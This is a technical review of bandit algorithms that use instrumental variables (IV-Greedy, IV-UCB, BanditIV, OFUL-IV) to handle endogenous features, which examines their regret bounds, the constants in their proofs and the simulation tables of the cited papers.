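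This derivation uses the typical size of the 2SLS error, which can differ greatly from its average size. *Two-Stage Least Squares is Inadmissible with Weak Instruments* (2026) notes that the mean squared error of 2SLS is infinite with fewer than three instruments, because the estimate occasionally takes extreme values. These extreme values do not change the order of the regret, because the regret in any round is at most the largest possible gap, however bad the estimate, and under the assumptions above the probability of a large error falls exponentially with T₁.

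Without the margin condition, near-ties may be common, and the loss in each later round can be of order 1/√T₁ instead of 1/T₁. Total regret is then of order T₁ + T/√T₁. The best choice of T₁ is of order T^(2/3), which gives sublinear regret of order T^(2/3).

Randomise-then-commit also has much weaker instrument requirements. It runs only arm-specific 2SLS, so it needs just one additional instrument for each endogenous feature and does not depend on the joint rank condition.

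If every arm receives the same shock, as the theorem assumes, committing to OLS estimates from the random rounds also gives regret of order √T, without any instruments. For a user who cares only about rewards, IV-Greedy in theory improves on this simple policy by reducing regret from order √T to order log T. A user who also wants the structural coefficients needs instruments with either policy, and IV-Greedy has the advantage of improving its estimates in every round.

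### How long the random phase must be

The theorem requires C₁ and C₂ to be "sufficiently large". Li and colleagues spell out what this means in their appendix, so one can check whether their own simulation meets the requirement. One of the conditions on the random phase is

C₁ ≥ ( 40K · max{ √(pq) v̄z̄, qz̄² } / s )².

Here s is the smallest singular value across two matrices from the random phase: the average products of the features with the instruments, and of the instruments with each other.

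The simulation has K = 2 arms, p = 3 features and q = 9 instruments. The instruments can be as large as 10, and the endogenous feature can reach about 15.7. The two expressions in the maximum are then about 814 and 900, so the numerator is 40 × 2 × 900 = 72,000.

The denominator s cannot exceed half the mean square of any single instrument. For the constant instrument, this limit is 0.5, so C₁ must be above 20 billion. The limit is stricter for the indicator for x ≥ 1.5, which equals 1 in about 13% of rounds. It means that s is at most 0.067 and C₁ must be at least 1.2 trillion. At that value, the random phase would outlast any horizon shorter than about 36 trillion rounds. Another of the theorem's conditions on C₁ is more than a million times stricter in this example.

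Li and colleagues used T₁ = 50 and T₂ = 100 with a horizon of 20,000, so C₁ and C₂ were both about 5. They describe these as moderate values that work in practice, and the average regret of IV-Greedy grew roughly in proportion to log t. The theorem does not explain this result because its conditions are far from satisfied.

The calculation also does not show that 50 random rounds are too few, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is strict because the proof allows for the most extreme values the instruments could take. The original instrument z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, restricted to values between 0 and 10, and it exceeds 6 in only about 0.3% of rounds. Raising the upper limit on the variables from 10 to 100 would barely change the simulated data but would multiply the required C₁ by 10,000.

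IV-Greedy's starting estimates in the simulation were poor. Randomise-then-commit used the same 50 random rounds and kept the resulting estimates, so its final estimates show how accurate IV-Greedy's starting estimates were. Its estimates of the first arm's coefficient on the endogenous feature had a standard deviation of about 2.1 across runs, compared with a true value of 4. IV-Greedy therefore worked with much less accurate starting estimates than the proof requires, at least on this problem.

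The theorem is little help in choosing T₁ and T₂ for a different problem, because its constants depend on the strength of the instruments, the spread of the shock and the frequency of near-ties, none of which the user knows in advance. A trial at a single horizon cannot show how the lengths should grow with T, since 50 rounds could be a fixed length or five times log T. A user can simulate problems that resemble the application, with several horizons and several lengths for each phase. The worst runs should be checked as well as the average, because the average may hardly change if an arm goes unused for thousands of rounds in a few runs.

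## The UCB policy with instruments, and how it compares

IV-Greedy has no mechanism designed to retry an arm it has stopped choosing. The 2022 version of Li and colleagues' paper also includes a UCB policy, IV-UCB, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward. Its proven regret bound is of order log² T, compared with log T for the greedy policy, and the 2023 revision drops IV-UCB. The two bounds do not establish which policy is better, and exploration may still help in cases the theorems exclude.

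### The index

IV-UCB goes through the same three phases as IV-Greedy. In the updating phase, it picks

aₜ = argmaxᵢ { vₜ'α̂ᵢ + σ̂ √(2θ log(t − T₁) · vₜ'Ω̂ᵢvₜ) },

with all estimates taken from the previous round. The user chooses θ, which sets the amount of exploration. With θ = 0 the second term disappears and the policy is IV-Greedy.

The matrix Ω̂ is a by-product of joint 2SLS:

Ω̂ = (Ṽ'PṼ)⁻¹,

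computed on all rounds since T₁. It has a row and a column for each coefficient of each arm, and Ω̂ᵢ is the block that belongs to arm i. The number σ̂ is the root mean square of the residuals R − Ṽα̂, which estimates the standard deviation of the shock. Together, σ̂√(v'Ω̂ᵢv) is the standard error of arm i's estimated reward at features v.

The remaining factor, √(2θ log(t − T₁)), is the number of standard errors the policy adds. With θ = 0.5 and T₁ = 50, as in the simulation below, the policy adds about 2.0 standard errors in round 101 and 3.1 in round 20,000. The policy has no joint estimate in the first updating round, so it uses the coefficients and standard errors from the random phase.

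### What happens to an unused arm

In LinUCB, the uncertainty term of an unused arm stays the same for any given features. Under joint 2SLS it grows.

Take the earlier example in which arm 2 is worth a known zero, arm 1 is worth av with a and v positive, and there is one instrument z. The formula for Ω̂ then gives arm 1's coefficient a standard error of

σ̂ √(Σ zₜ²) / |Σ zₜvₜ|,

where the upper sum covers all rounds since T₁ and the lower sum covers only the rounds of arm 1. While the algorithm leaves arm 1 unused, the lower sum is fixed and the upper one keeps growing. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the standard error.

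After a bad draw, the greedy policy leaves arm 1 unused for an expected time of order √T, until a random walk brings it back. Under IV-UCB, the bonus grows like √(t log t), while the random walk typically moves only about √t. A rough calculation suggests that the probability of arm 1 still being unused after t rounds therefore falls faster than any power of t, so the expected time it stays unused remains bounded as T grows.

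The same growth is harmful when the arm should be abandoned. Suppose a is negative, so arm 1 is never optimal. After n pulls of arm 1 in t rounds, its bonus is of order √(t log t)/n. The policy keeps returning to the arm until n is of order √(t log t), which makes regret of order √(T log T). With exogenous features and a separate OLS regression for each arm, a UCB policy needs only about log T pulls to discard such an arm. IV-Greedy also returns to it too often, because its estimation error is of order √t/n. The joint rank condition excludes this case from both policies' theorems, so a user who suspects an arm is never the best choice should test it in the random phase and remove it before joint estimation starts.

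### The regret bound

Li and colleagues prove that IV-UCB has regret of order log² T under the same assumptions as for IV-Greedy, again when the lengths of the random and frozen phases are sufficiently large multiples of log T.

In IV-Greedy, the matrix of average products between features and instruments affects the choice of arm only through the coefficient estimates. In IV-UCB, it also enters the index directly, through Ω̂, so an inaccurate matrix can lead to a wrong choice even when the coefficients are accurate. That choice then affects the next matrix. The proof by induction for IV-UCB must therefore show that all past matrices are close to their limits, along with the coefficients and the estimated variance of the shock.

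The leading term of the explicit bound is

4(K − 1)Lpv̄² (c + √(θh(σ² + Δ)))² log² T.

K, L, p and v̄ mean the same as in the bound for IV-Greedy. The constant c bounds the error of the coefficients, σ² is the variance of the shock and Δ is the error allowed in estimating it. The constant h is larger when the instruments are weaker. Halving the smallest singular value of Σ\*vz, with everything else fixed, multiplies h by 4.

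Setting θ = 0 in this formula gives the greedy policy, but the log² T term remains because the formula still contains c. The regret of IV-Greedy is known to be of order log T, so part of the extra logarithm comes from the method of proof. The IV-UCB proof uses an error bound of order √(log T/t) that holds in all rounds at once with high probability, while the IV-Greedy proof uses the average squared error, which is of order 1/t, without a logarithm.

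### What the bounds leave open

Actual regret may be much smaller than its upper bound, so a policy with a log² T bound could still have lower regret on every problem than one with a log T bound. Proving that IV-Greedy is better would require a lower bound on IV-UCB's regret that exceeds the upper bound for IV-Greedy, and Li and colleagues do not give one.

They attribute the extra factor to the bonus, which they describe as an additional source of error that takes longer to eliminate. A rough calculation supports this explanation. When two arms are nearly equal, IV-UCB picks the one with the larger bonus if the true gap is smaller than the difference between the bonuses, which is of order √(log t/t). If near-ties are about as common as the margin condition allows, such contexts arise with a probability of the same order, and each adds regret of up to that order. The expected regret in round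 t is then of order log t/t, which sums to order log² T over T rounds. This calculation does not apply if the arms have equal bonuses wherever they tie. So for a fixed positive θ, IV-UCB probably has higher regret than IV-Greedy in the very long run, if the conditions of both theorems hold.

Under those conditions, however, exploration adds little, because the long preparatory phases already make the algorithm very unlikely to neglect a good arm. The proof for IV-UCB treats the bonus only as an error that must shrink, and never uses the fact that the bonus makes the algorithm return to neglected arms.

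With short preparatory phases, the ranking could reverse. If a fixed share of greedy runs abandon a good arm for on the order of √T rounds, these runs eventually dominate average regret. At T = 20,000, √T is about 141 and log² T is about 98, while at T = 1,000,000 they are 1,000 and about 191. The constants in front of these terms are unknown, so this comparison shows only how the balance changes as T grows.

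Li and colleagues caution that IV-UCB may have lower regret than IV-Greedy at a given finite horizon. Exploration seems most likely to help in two situations. In the first, the random phase produces poor estimates, for instance because the instruments are weak or T₁ is small, and the frozen phase then repeats the same wrong choices. In the second, an arm is rarely optimal, so a few unlucky rounds can make up most of the evidence about it.

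### The simulation

The 2022 version compares five algorithms on the two-arm problem described earlier, with the same nine instruments. The endogenous feature d and the shock are

d = √x + 0.5z + 1.5η and ε = 2η + independent noise,

so the unobserved η affects both. Li and colleagues ran each algorithm 1,000 times for 20,000 rounds. All five start with 50 random rounds, and IV-Greedy and IV-UCB then have a frozen phase of 50 rounds.

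Besides IV-Greedy and IV-UCB, the comparison includes a UCB policy with arm-specific 2SLS, a UCB policy with OLS, and randomise-then-commit. The three UCB policies use θ = 0.5.

After roughly 5,000 rounds, regret grows more and more slowly under IV-Greedy and IV-UCB, but not under the other three policies. The paper plots regret but doesn't list the final totals. The vertical axis reaches about 300 for IV-Greedy and 500 for IV-UCB, which suggests that IV-Greedy lost less on this problem. Going by the stated distributions, about 70 of the total comes from the 50 random rounds.

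Li and colleagues regress IV-Greedy's regret on log t (R² = 0.99) and IV-UCB's regret on log² t (R² = 0.88). R² is a weak test of the theory because any steadily rising curve fits a logarithm fairly well, although they call these results strong evidence. The following table gives the R² that exact growth curves would produce if the regression weighted all 20,000 rounds equally.

| Exact growth of regret | R² on log t | R² on log² t |
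|---|---|---|
| log t | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| log² t | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| √t | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| t | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The result for IV-Greedy fits poorly with regret of order √t or t, but it does not distinguish log t from log² t. The 0.88 for IV-UCB is only slightly above what perfectly linear regret would give. The growth of IV-UCB's regret visibly slows, so it is not linear, but log² t does not describe the curve well over this horizon either.

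### Bias and spread of the coefficients

The next table gives the average bias of each coefficient after 20,000 rounds, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Coefficient (true value) | IV-Greedy | IV-UCB | Arm-specific 2SLS, UCB | OLS, UCB | Randomise-then-commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, d (4) | 0.009 (0.112) | 0.004 (0.079) | −0.566 (0.028) | 0.680 (0.016) | −0.116 (1.177) |
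| Arm 1, constant (1) | −0.049 (0.527) | −0.020 (0.352) | 2.565 (0.075) | −0.828 (0.059) | 0.124 (1.218) |
| Arm 1, x (4) | 0.007 (0.092) | 0.003 (0.080) | −0.634 (0.025) | −0.308 (0.021) | 0.083 (1.002) |
| Arm 2, d (2) | −0.002 (0.032) | −0.002 (0.034) | −0.736 (0.064) | 0.527 (0.030) | −0.174 (1.543) |
| Arm 2, constant (8) | 0.004 (0.041) | 0.004 (0.043) | 0.784 (0.057) | −0.524 (0.029) | 0.160 (1.757) |
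| Arm 2, x (2) | −0.004 (0.037) | −0.004 (0.039) | −0.949 (0.051) | −1.183 (0.050) | 0.132 (1.299) |

With joint 2SLS, both policies produce estimates with almost no bias. IV-UCB estimates the first arm's coefficients more precisely than IV-Greedy, with standard deviations 13% to 33% lower, but its standard deviations for the second arm are about 5% higher. One would expect this if the bonus moved some rounds from the second arm to the first, which is optimal in only about a fifth of rounds. Such a shift would make the first arm's estimates more precise but reduce reward in rounds where the second arm is better.

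The policies with arm-specific 2SLS and OLS produce estimates that vary little between runs but are biased. Randomise-then-commit has modest biases, but its estimates vary enough that a single run can easily miss a coefficient by 1 or 2.

### Which part of the OLS bias cancels

Both arms receive the same shock in this simulation, so only the difference between their biases affects reward. The last column of the table shows the bias that OLS would have if the algorithm picked arms at random, calculated from the stated distributions.

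| Feature | OLS bias, arm 1 | OLS bias, arm 2 | Difference | Bias on random rounds, either arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Constant | −0.83 | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.94 |
| x | −0.31 | −1.18 | 0.88 | −0.45 |

On random rounds, the whole bias would cancel. Under the UCB policy, most of the bias in the coefficient on d still cancels, even though d is the endogenous feature. The largest remaining error is in the coefficient on x, which is exogenous. The average shock depends on d − √x, and √x rises fastest when x is small. The algorithm mostly uses the second arm when x is low and the first when x is high, so the two regressions fit straight lines to different parts of the √x curve.

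The first arm's true advantage over the second is −7 + 2x + 2d, while the average OLS estimates give −7.30 + 2.88x + 2.15d. At x = 1, the algorithm should switch to the first arm when d exceeds 2.5. It switches at about 2.06 with the OLS estimates and at about 1.34 with the arm-specific 2SLS estimates.

A policy that acted on these final coefficients would lose roughly 0.05 per round with OLS and 0.35 with arm-specific 2SLS, averaged over the stated distributions of x and d. Using instruments separately for each arm therefore loses about seven times as much here as ignoring endogeneity. The two methods' biases in the coefficient on d are similar in size, so someone who looked only at that coefficient would miss this difference.

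The OLS policy's loss still adds up to about 1,000 over 20,000 rounds. But the comparison doesn't include a policy that commits to OLS estimates from a longer random phase, so this loss doesn't show that good choices in this problem require instruments.

### Two tables for one design

The 2023 revision by Li and colleagues repeats the IV-Greedy simulation with the same stated distributions, coefficients, instruments, phase lengths and number of runs. Yet the standard deviation of the first arm's coefficient on d is 0.677, compared with 0.112 in the 2022 table, while the second arm's standard deviations hardly change.

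This affects the earlier comparison of typical errors for this coefficient, which used the 2023 table and slightly favoured arm-specific 2SLS. In the 2022 table, joint 2SLS has a much smaller typical error, 0.11 against 0.57 for arm-specific 2SLS.

Neither version explains the change. A very small number of bad runs may have caused it, although this is an inference from the tables. If 999 runs had a standard deviation of 0.112, one more run with an error of about −21 would raise the overall standard deviation to 0.677. It would also lower the average bias by 0.021, close to the observed change from 0.009 to −0.009. In such a run, the first arm's estimated slope on d would be about −17 instead of 4, and the algorithm would almost never choose that arm.

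The short frozen phase makes such a run plausible. Even if the algorithm always picked the better arm, roughly one run in 1,000 would use the first arm in fewer than three of the phase's 50 rounds. That is too few to estimate three coefficients, so Ṽ'PṼ has no inverse. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, and the bonus in IV-UCB would not help because it requires the same inverse. Inaccurate starting estimates would make the problem more common.

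Never using the first arm adds about 0.35 to regret per round, or 7,000 over the horizon, but one such run among 1,000 raises average regret by only about 7.

Bad runs cannot explain every difference between the tables, though. For the OLS policy, the average bias of the second arm's coefficient on d is 0.527 in 2022 and 0.399 in 2023. The difference is more than 50 times its standard error, so Li and colleagues must have changed something in the simulation. They may have changed θ, since the 2023 version does not state its value for this policy. An unreported change could also have affected IV-Greedy. The estimates and arm counts from each run would show whether one abandoned arm explains the larger spread, but both versions report only averages, standard deviations and confidence intervals.

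## Linear bandits with one shared coefficient vector

In the model of Li and colleagues, all arms face the same features and each arm has its own coefficients. Many applications have the opposite structure. A platform that recommends products knows the price and quality of each one, and may assume that buyers respond to price in the same way whichever product they see. The reward of arm a is then

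Rₜ = xₜ,ₐ'β + eₜ,ₐ,

where xₜ,ₐ holds the p features of arm a in round t, and β is the same for every arm. The shock is e here because this literature uses ε for the probability of a random choice.

With a shared β, every round gives information about every arm, including arms the algorithm has never tried. The learner also needs far fewer instruments. With 10 features and 20 articles, joint 2SLS needs at least 200 instruments if each article has its own coefficient vector, but a shared vector needs only 10, regardless of the number of articles. These counts include exogenous features, which serve as their own instruments.

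The OLS bias does not cancel when the learner compares arms with different features, even if every arm receives the same shock, as in the example by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

### OFUL, the standard optimistic algorithm

For exogenous features, the standard algorithm is OFUL, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2011. The name stands for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits. After each round, the algorithm computes

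A = λI + Σ xx' and β̂ = A⁻¹ Σ xR,

where the sums run over the features and rewards of all the arms chosen so far and λ is a small positive number. It then draws an ellipsoid around β̂ that contains the true β with high probability in all rounds at once. Finally, it picks the arm whose reward would be highest under the most favourable coefficients in the ellipsoid. This is the same as picking the arm with the largest

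x'β̂ + r √(x'A⁻¹x),

where r is the radius of the ellipsoid, of order √(p log T). The bonus has the same form as in LinUCB, but all arms share one matrix A.

*Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) outlines the usual regret proof. The loss in a round is at most proportional to the estimation error, measured by A, times the length of the chosen feature vector, measured by A⁻¹. The error is at most r. The squared lengths add up to only about p log T over all rounds, because each informative round shortens later vectors in similar directions. The lengths therefore add up to at most about √(pT log T), and multiplying by r gives regret of order p√T log T.

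If the features are endogenous, the ellipsoid shrinks around the wrong vector, as the confidence bounds of other UCB policies do.

### BanditIV and ε-BanditIV

Zhang and colleagues replace the OLS estimate in OFUL with 2SLS. Each arm has a vector z of k instruments, with k at least p, and its features follow

x = Γ'z + u,

where Γ is an unknown matrix and u is the part of the features that the instruments do not explain. Features are endogenous because u is correlated with the shock. The ε-BanditIV algorithm repeats these steps:

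1. Run 2SLS on the arms chosen so far. The first stage gives an estimate of Γ and the second an estimate of β.
2. Build one confidence set for Γ and another for β.
3. Look at the instruments of the available arms. With probability εₜ, pick an arm at random. Otherwise, pick the arm with the largest possible value of z'Γβ, where Γ and β can be anything in their confidence sets.
4. Observe the features and reward of that arm.

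BanditIV is the same algorithm without random choices. The algorithm needs two confidence sets because the features are unknown when it chooses, so both the features an instrument value will produce and the effect of those features on the reward are uncertain. The maximum in step 3 is easy to find with a single feature, but with several, Γ and β multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex, so an exact solution may require a lot of computation.

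The regret theorem gives a bound of order k√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the random rounds. The proof in the appendix does not quite support this formula. One part of the proof contains the product of both confidence radii and a factor p, but the theorem omits one radius and p. Restoring them makes the bound grow faster with the number of features and changes its growth in T by at most logarithmic factors.

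### How often to choose at random

Random rounds reduce reward but keep the instrument values varied, and the learner needs that variation to estimate β. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate of β is consistent if tεₜ² goes to infinity. To keep regret at order √T, εₜ can exceed order 1/√t by at most logarithmic factors. They suggest εₜ = √(log t/t), which meets both conditions, since tεₜ² is then log t.

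| Probability εₜ | Expected random rounds by T = 2,000 | Does tεₜ² go to infinity? | Order of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 88 | No | √T |
| √(log t/t) | 207 | Yes | √(T log T) |
| t^(−1/3) | 237 | Yes | T^(2/3) |
| 0.1 | 200 | Yes | T |

With the suggested schedule, about 10% of the first 2,000 rounds are random. The probability that a round is random peaks at about 0.6 in round 3 and falls to 0.06 by round 2,000. Over a million rounds, about 6,800, or 0.7%, are expected to be random.

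The consistency condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The self-normalised bounds of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the squared error of an exogenous regression is at most of order log t divided by the variation in the least-explored direction, so the number of random rounds only has to grow faster than log t. An exploration rate of 1/√t, which fails the condition in the table, would give consistent estimates in both stages. More random rounds would still make the estimates more precise.

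### Choosing before the features appear

Zhang and colleagues describe a problem in which the learner sees the features of every arm before choosing. In their algorithm, however, the learner chooses an instrument value first and sees the features afterwards. Their definition of regret matches the algorithm, because it compares arms by the value of their predicted features, z'Γβ.

The four-case example shows the difference. Suppose there are two arms, and in each round each arm independently draws one of the four cases, with feature d = 2z + u and reward d + u. The learner can pick the arm with the higher z or, if the features are visible, the arm with the higher d. It breaks ties with a coin flip.

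| Rule | Average reward | Average predicted value, 2z | Long-run 2SLS slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Higher d | 2.125 | 1.375 | 0.80 |

Picking by d earns 0.625 more per round, because a high d is valuable in itself and also signals a positive shock. But the rule is 0.125 worse when regret is computed on predicted features. That measure is right only if the features appear after the choice, as when an advertiser chooses a bid before learning whether it has won the auction.

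The order also matters for estimation, as the last column shows. If the learner picks arms by z, the shock still averages zero at each value of z, so 2SLS recovers the true slope of 1. If it picks by d, endogeneity spillover makes the instrument correlated with the shock among the chosen arms. Pooling all rounds in one regression does not prevent this, because the arms have separate shocks.

### Running OFUL on the instruments alone

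If the learner must choose before the features appear, it can maximise reward without 2SLS. Substituting the equation for x into the reward equation gives what econometricians call the reduced form:

R = z'δ + w, where δ = Γβ and w = u'β + e.

The instruments are uncorrelated with u and e, and so with w. The problem is then an ordinary linear bandit with the instruments as features and δ as coefficients. The best arm has the largest z'δ, which is also how Zhang and colleagues define it.

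OFUL can therefore use z instead of x as its features. If w has mean zero and light tails given z and the past, the standard analysis applies, and regret is of order k√T up to logarithmic factors. BanditIV has no better guarantee. Zhang and colleagues derive the reduced form as a step in their analysis but do not include OFUL on z in their comparisons.

In the four-case example, OFUL on z learns that the average reward is 0 when z = 0 and 2 when z = 1. It does not learn whether changing z from 0 to 1 raises the feature by 2 with a slope of 1 or by 1 with a slope of 2, but both explanations lead to the same choice.

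The second stage could still improve estimates of δ when there are many more instruments than features. The reduced form estimates the k entries of δ as unrelated parameters, while 2SLS uses the fact that they depend on only p coefficients once Γ is known. The size of any improvement depends on how precisely the first stage estimates Γ, and BanditIV's regret bound does not reflect any improvement.

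A learner needs the second stage to estimate β itself. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (Zhao, Jun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the level with the largest effect is not the best one to promote. An online service has six membership levels, whose effects on the outcome are 1, −0.95, 0, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.99. The service can promote a level, but some users choose a neighbouring one. The outcome would be best if everyone had the first level. But when the service promotes that level, about a fifth of users choose worse ones, mostly the second, so the average effect of the promotion is only about 0.62. Promoting the sixth level has an average effect of about 0.98, because its neighbour is almost as good.

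A service that will always work through promotions should promote the sixth level, which it can identify from the reduced form alone. It needs β if it plans to move everyone to one level, in which case it should choose the first. In 100 simulations, a UCB policy that chose promotions by their average outcome and then used OLS to recommend a level never recommended the first level. Replacing OLS with an instrumental estimate helped, but the policy still failed in some runs because it had concentrated on promoting the sixth level. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm instead chooses promotions to learn about the levels, and it succeeded much more often.

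### Online 2SLS and two kinds of regret

Della Vecchia and Basu begin with a prediction problem without arms, in which an analyst receives a stream of features, instruments and outcomes and must predict each outcome before seeing it. Their method, online 2SLS, updates both regressions after every observation. The computation per update depends on p and k but not on how much data has arrived.

They measure performance in two ways. Identification regret adds up the squared differences between the estimated and true structural values:

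Σₜ (xₜ'βₜ₋₁ − xₜ'β)².

Oracle regret compares squared prediction errors with those of an oracle that knows β:

Σₜ [ (Rₜ − xₜ'βₜ₋₁)² − (Rₜ − xₜ'β)² ].

Online 2SLS has identification regret of order pk log² T. Its oracle regret is of the same order plus a term of order γ√(kT), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures the covariance between the shock and the unexplained part of the features.

Expanding the square shows where the extra term comes from. The oracle regret in one round is

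(xₜ'(β − βₜ₋₁))² + 2eₜ xₜ'(β − βₜ₋₁).

The first part is the identification regret. With exogenous features, the second part averages to zero because the shock is unrelated to the features. With endogenous features, structural forecasts omit the part of the shock that x could predict, and coefficient errors interact with that part. These errors are of order √(k/t), up to logarithmic factors, so their sum over T rounds is of order √(kT).

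The second part can be positive or negative. If the 2SLS estimate lies on the OLS side of β, its predictions are better than the oracle's. The √T term is therefore an upper limit on the loss in a run, and the average over many runs may be much smaller.

Oracle regret also understates what a forecaster gives up by using structural coefficients, because the oracle uses them too. In the four-case example, a learner who converged to the OLS line would have an oracle regret of about −0.5 per round. Della Vecchia and Basu define a third measure, population regret, which compares the learner with the best linear predictor in hindsight. They show that with endogenous features, expected population regret and expected oracle regret differ by at least a constant times T. They also point out that when outcomes are bounded, existing online regression methods achieve regret of order log T even with endogenous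 features.

They also equate the extra term with the self-fulfilling bias that Li and colleagues describe. But in this problem the estimates do not affect which data arrive, so there is no feedback that could confirm a wrong estimate.

### OFUL-IV

For the bandit problem, Della Vecchia and Basu assume that the learner sees the features of every arm, chooses one, and then sees the instruments and reward of that arm. In their food-price example, a restaurant owner chooses a price, and each price goes with a supplier and a cost of raw materials. Their algorithm, OFUL-IV, picks the arm with the largest

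x'β̂ + √b · √(x'Ĥ⁻¹x), with Ĥ = Γ̂'(Z'Z + λI)Γ̂.

Here β̂ is the 2SLS estimate, Γ̂ is the first-stage estimate, and Z holds the instruments of the arms chosen so far. Ĥ has the same role as A in OFUL, but it counts only the variation in the features that comes from the instruments. The squared radius b is

b = 2σ² log( det(Z'Z + λI)^(1/2) λ^(−k/2) / δ ),

where σ² limits the spread of the shock and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The radius is of order √(k log T).

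This ellipsoid avoids a weakness in the proof for BanditIV, which treats the predicted features as fixed before the shocks, although they come from a first stage that uses the same confounded data. Della Vecchia and Basu bound the sum of instruments times shocks, Z'e, where each term has mean zero even though Γ̂ depends on the data. The radius also does not depend on the length of β, because 2SLS applies both stages to the same rounds and the first-stage errors cancel. Zhao and colleagues estimate the first stage on separate data, which makes the two stages independent but adds a term proportional to the length of β to their interval.

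OFUL-IV has regret of order √(pkT) log T. When there are as many instruments as features, this becomes p√T log T, which is the same order as OFUL achieves with exogenous features and the lowest possible up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem depends on two conditions that the algorithm's own choices can violate:

- **Uncorrelated instruments among the chosen arms.** OFUL-IV chooses by x, so if each arm has its own shock, the spillover in the two-arm example applies and 2SLS converges to 0.80 instead of 1.
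- **Varied data in every round.** The smallest singular value of the average of zx' must stay above a fixed positive number at all times. With more than one feature, this is impossible in the first round, when the matrix has rank 1. It can also fail later if the learner settles on one price and one supplier, since the data then stop varying.

The second condition also makes the exploration bonus less important. If the data are always varied enough, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√t whatever the learner does. A greedy policy with the same estimates would then also have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

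### The OFUL-IV experiments

In the simulations by Della Vecchia and Basu, the unexplained part of the features, u, and the shock are each the same for every arm in a round. Adding u does not change the arms' ranking, so the best arm depends only on z and the spillover largely disappears. The shock is ρ times the first entry of u, plus independent noise, so ρ sets the strength of the confounding.

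The main comparison uses 8 features, 16 instruments and 5,000 rounds, with ρ equal to 1 or 2. OFUL-IV had lower average regret than OFUL over 20 runs, and its advantage was larger when ρ was 2.

The stated distributions let us estimate how much OFUL's bias matters. Every true coefficient is −0.35. On randomly chosen rounds, OLS adds ρ/2 to the first coefficient, making it 0.15 when ρ = 1 and 0.65 when ρ = 2. A learner with these coefficients prefers arms with a high first feature, although that feature lowers the reward. Since the instruments are independent and normal, the learner would obtain 87% of the best policy's average gain over random choice when ρ = 1 and 57% when ρ = 2, for any number of arms. The linear bias causes a substantial loss here, unlike in the model of Li and colleagues.

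Because every arm receives the same shock in this design, the problem also fits the model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose randomised algorithm needs no instruments. Della Vecchia and Basu say their problem differs because that model assumes arm-independent noise, but the noise in their own simulations is also arm-independent.

They compare OFUL-IV with OFUL on the reduced form, which had higher regret. They attribute this to the larger noise of the reduced form, whose variance they give as 2(‖β‖²σᵤ² + σₑ²), where σᵤ² is the variance of each entry of u and σₑ² that of the shock. They add that the learner would have to know a bound on the length of β. But the formula is an upper bound, and it ignores that u'β and e can partly offset each other. With two features and a β of length 1, as in their description of the set-up, the variance of the reduced-form noise w is 1.6 when ρ = 1 and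 3.2 when ρ = 2, while the variance of the structural shock is 2 and 5. The reduced form is then less noisy, and its disadvantage comes from a confidence radius wider than necessary. With a much longer β, the reduced form would be noisier.

### The BanditIV experiments

Zhang and colleagues simulate 50 arms over 2,000 rounds, with one feature and either one or two instruments. The instruments are uniform between −3 and 3, and the confounding strength ρ is 0.5, 1 or 2. They compare BanditIV and ε-BanditIV with OFUL and with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible coefficient vector at random in each round and acts as if it were true. In every setting, both instrumental algorithms had lower regret and estimated the coefficients more accurately than the other two, and the gap widened as ρ increased. BanditIV had lower regret than ε-BanditIV but estimated β less accurately.

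A biased coefficient probably explains little of the difference in regret, because with a single feature the ranking of the arms depends only on the coefficient's sign. If β and Γ are 1, as in the paper's test of its confidence intervals, the OLS slope on random rounds with one instrument has the correct sign for all three values of ρ, at about 1.12, 1.25 and 1.50.

The measure of regret may matter more. Suppose OFUL sees the features and picks the arm with the highest x. By a rough calculation, that arm's predicted value is about 0.4 per round below that of the arm with the highest z, or about 800 over 2,000 rounds. But its actual reward averages about 4.0 + 1.6ρ, compared with 2.9 for the arm with the highest z. OFUL would therefore have higher regret under this measure despite earning more reward. This effect alone does not explain why the gap widens with ρ.

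The second experiment concerns real-time bidding, in which advertisers bid for a space on a web page while the page loads. Revenue is

β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the advertiser wins) + shock,

and β₁ is the value of showing the advertisement. Winning is endogenous because competitors may bid more when demand is high. In the second-price auction that Zhang and colleagues assume, the winner pays the highest competing bid, so the best bid is β₁ itself. An advertiser with a biased estimate of β₁ therefore bids too much or too little.

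The experiment covers 2,000 auctions for telecom advertisements, with bids and prices from iPinYou, a public dataset of advertising auctions. After the last auction, the coefficient errors of OFUL and Thompson sampling were more than three times those of the instrumental algorithms when ρ was 1 or 2, and about 2.7 times when ρ was 0.5. The instrumental algorithms also had clearly lower regret.

However, Zhang and colleagues generated the instrument artificially, so it is valid by construction. The experiment shows that the method works with realistic prices if a good instrument exists, but not that advertisers have one. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the intensity of political advertising, which displaces commercial advertisements. That would help to estimate β₁, but it is the same for every bid in a given auction, so the algorithm could not use it alone to choose between bids. A randomised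 bid would be a more natural instrument because it changes the chance of winning and, under the revenue equation above, affects revenue in no other way.

### Instruments from repeated measurements

*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) later applied the same ideas to a related problem, in which a planner offers incentives to a group of people and learns from their responses. Noise changes the incentive that people respond to, so the responses used as regressors are correlated with the error and least squares is biased. To correct this, the planner issues the same incentive three times in selected rounds. Repeated readings with independent noise can act as instruments for one another because they share the signal but not the errors. A learner who controls the incentive can therefore create instruments without finding an outside variable.

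Others have worked on the regression itself. Shao covers instrumental regression where the effect can be any function of the action, not only a linear one. *Differentially Private Two-Stage Gradient Descent for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) develops a version that protects the privacy of the people in the data.

### Why the √T and log T bounds cannot be ranked

IV-Greedy has a regret bound of order log T, while the bounds for BanditIV and OFUL-IV are of order √T. These bounds apply to different problems, so they do not imply that IV-Greedy learns faster.

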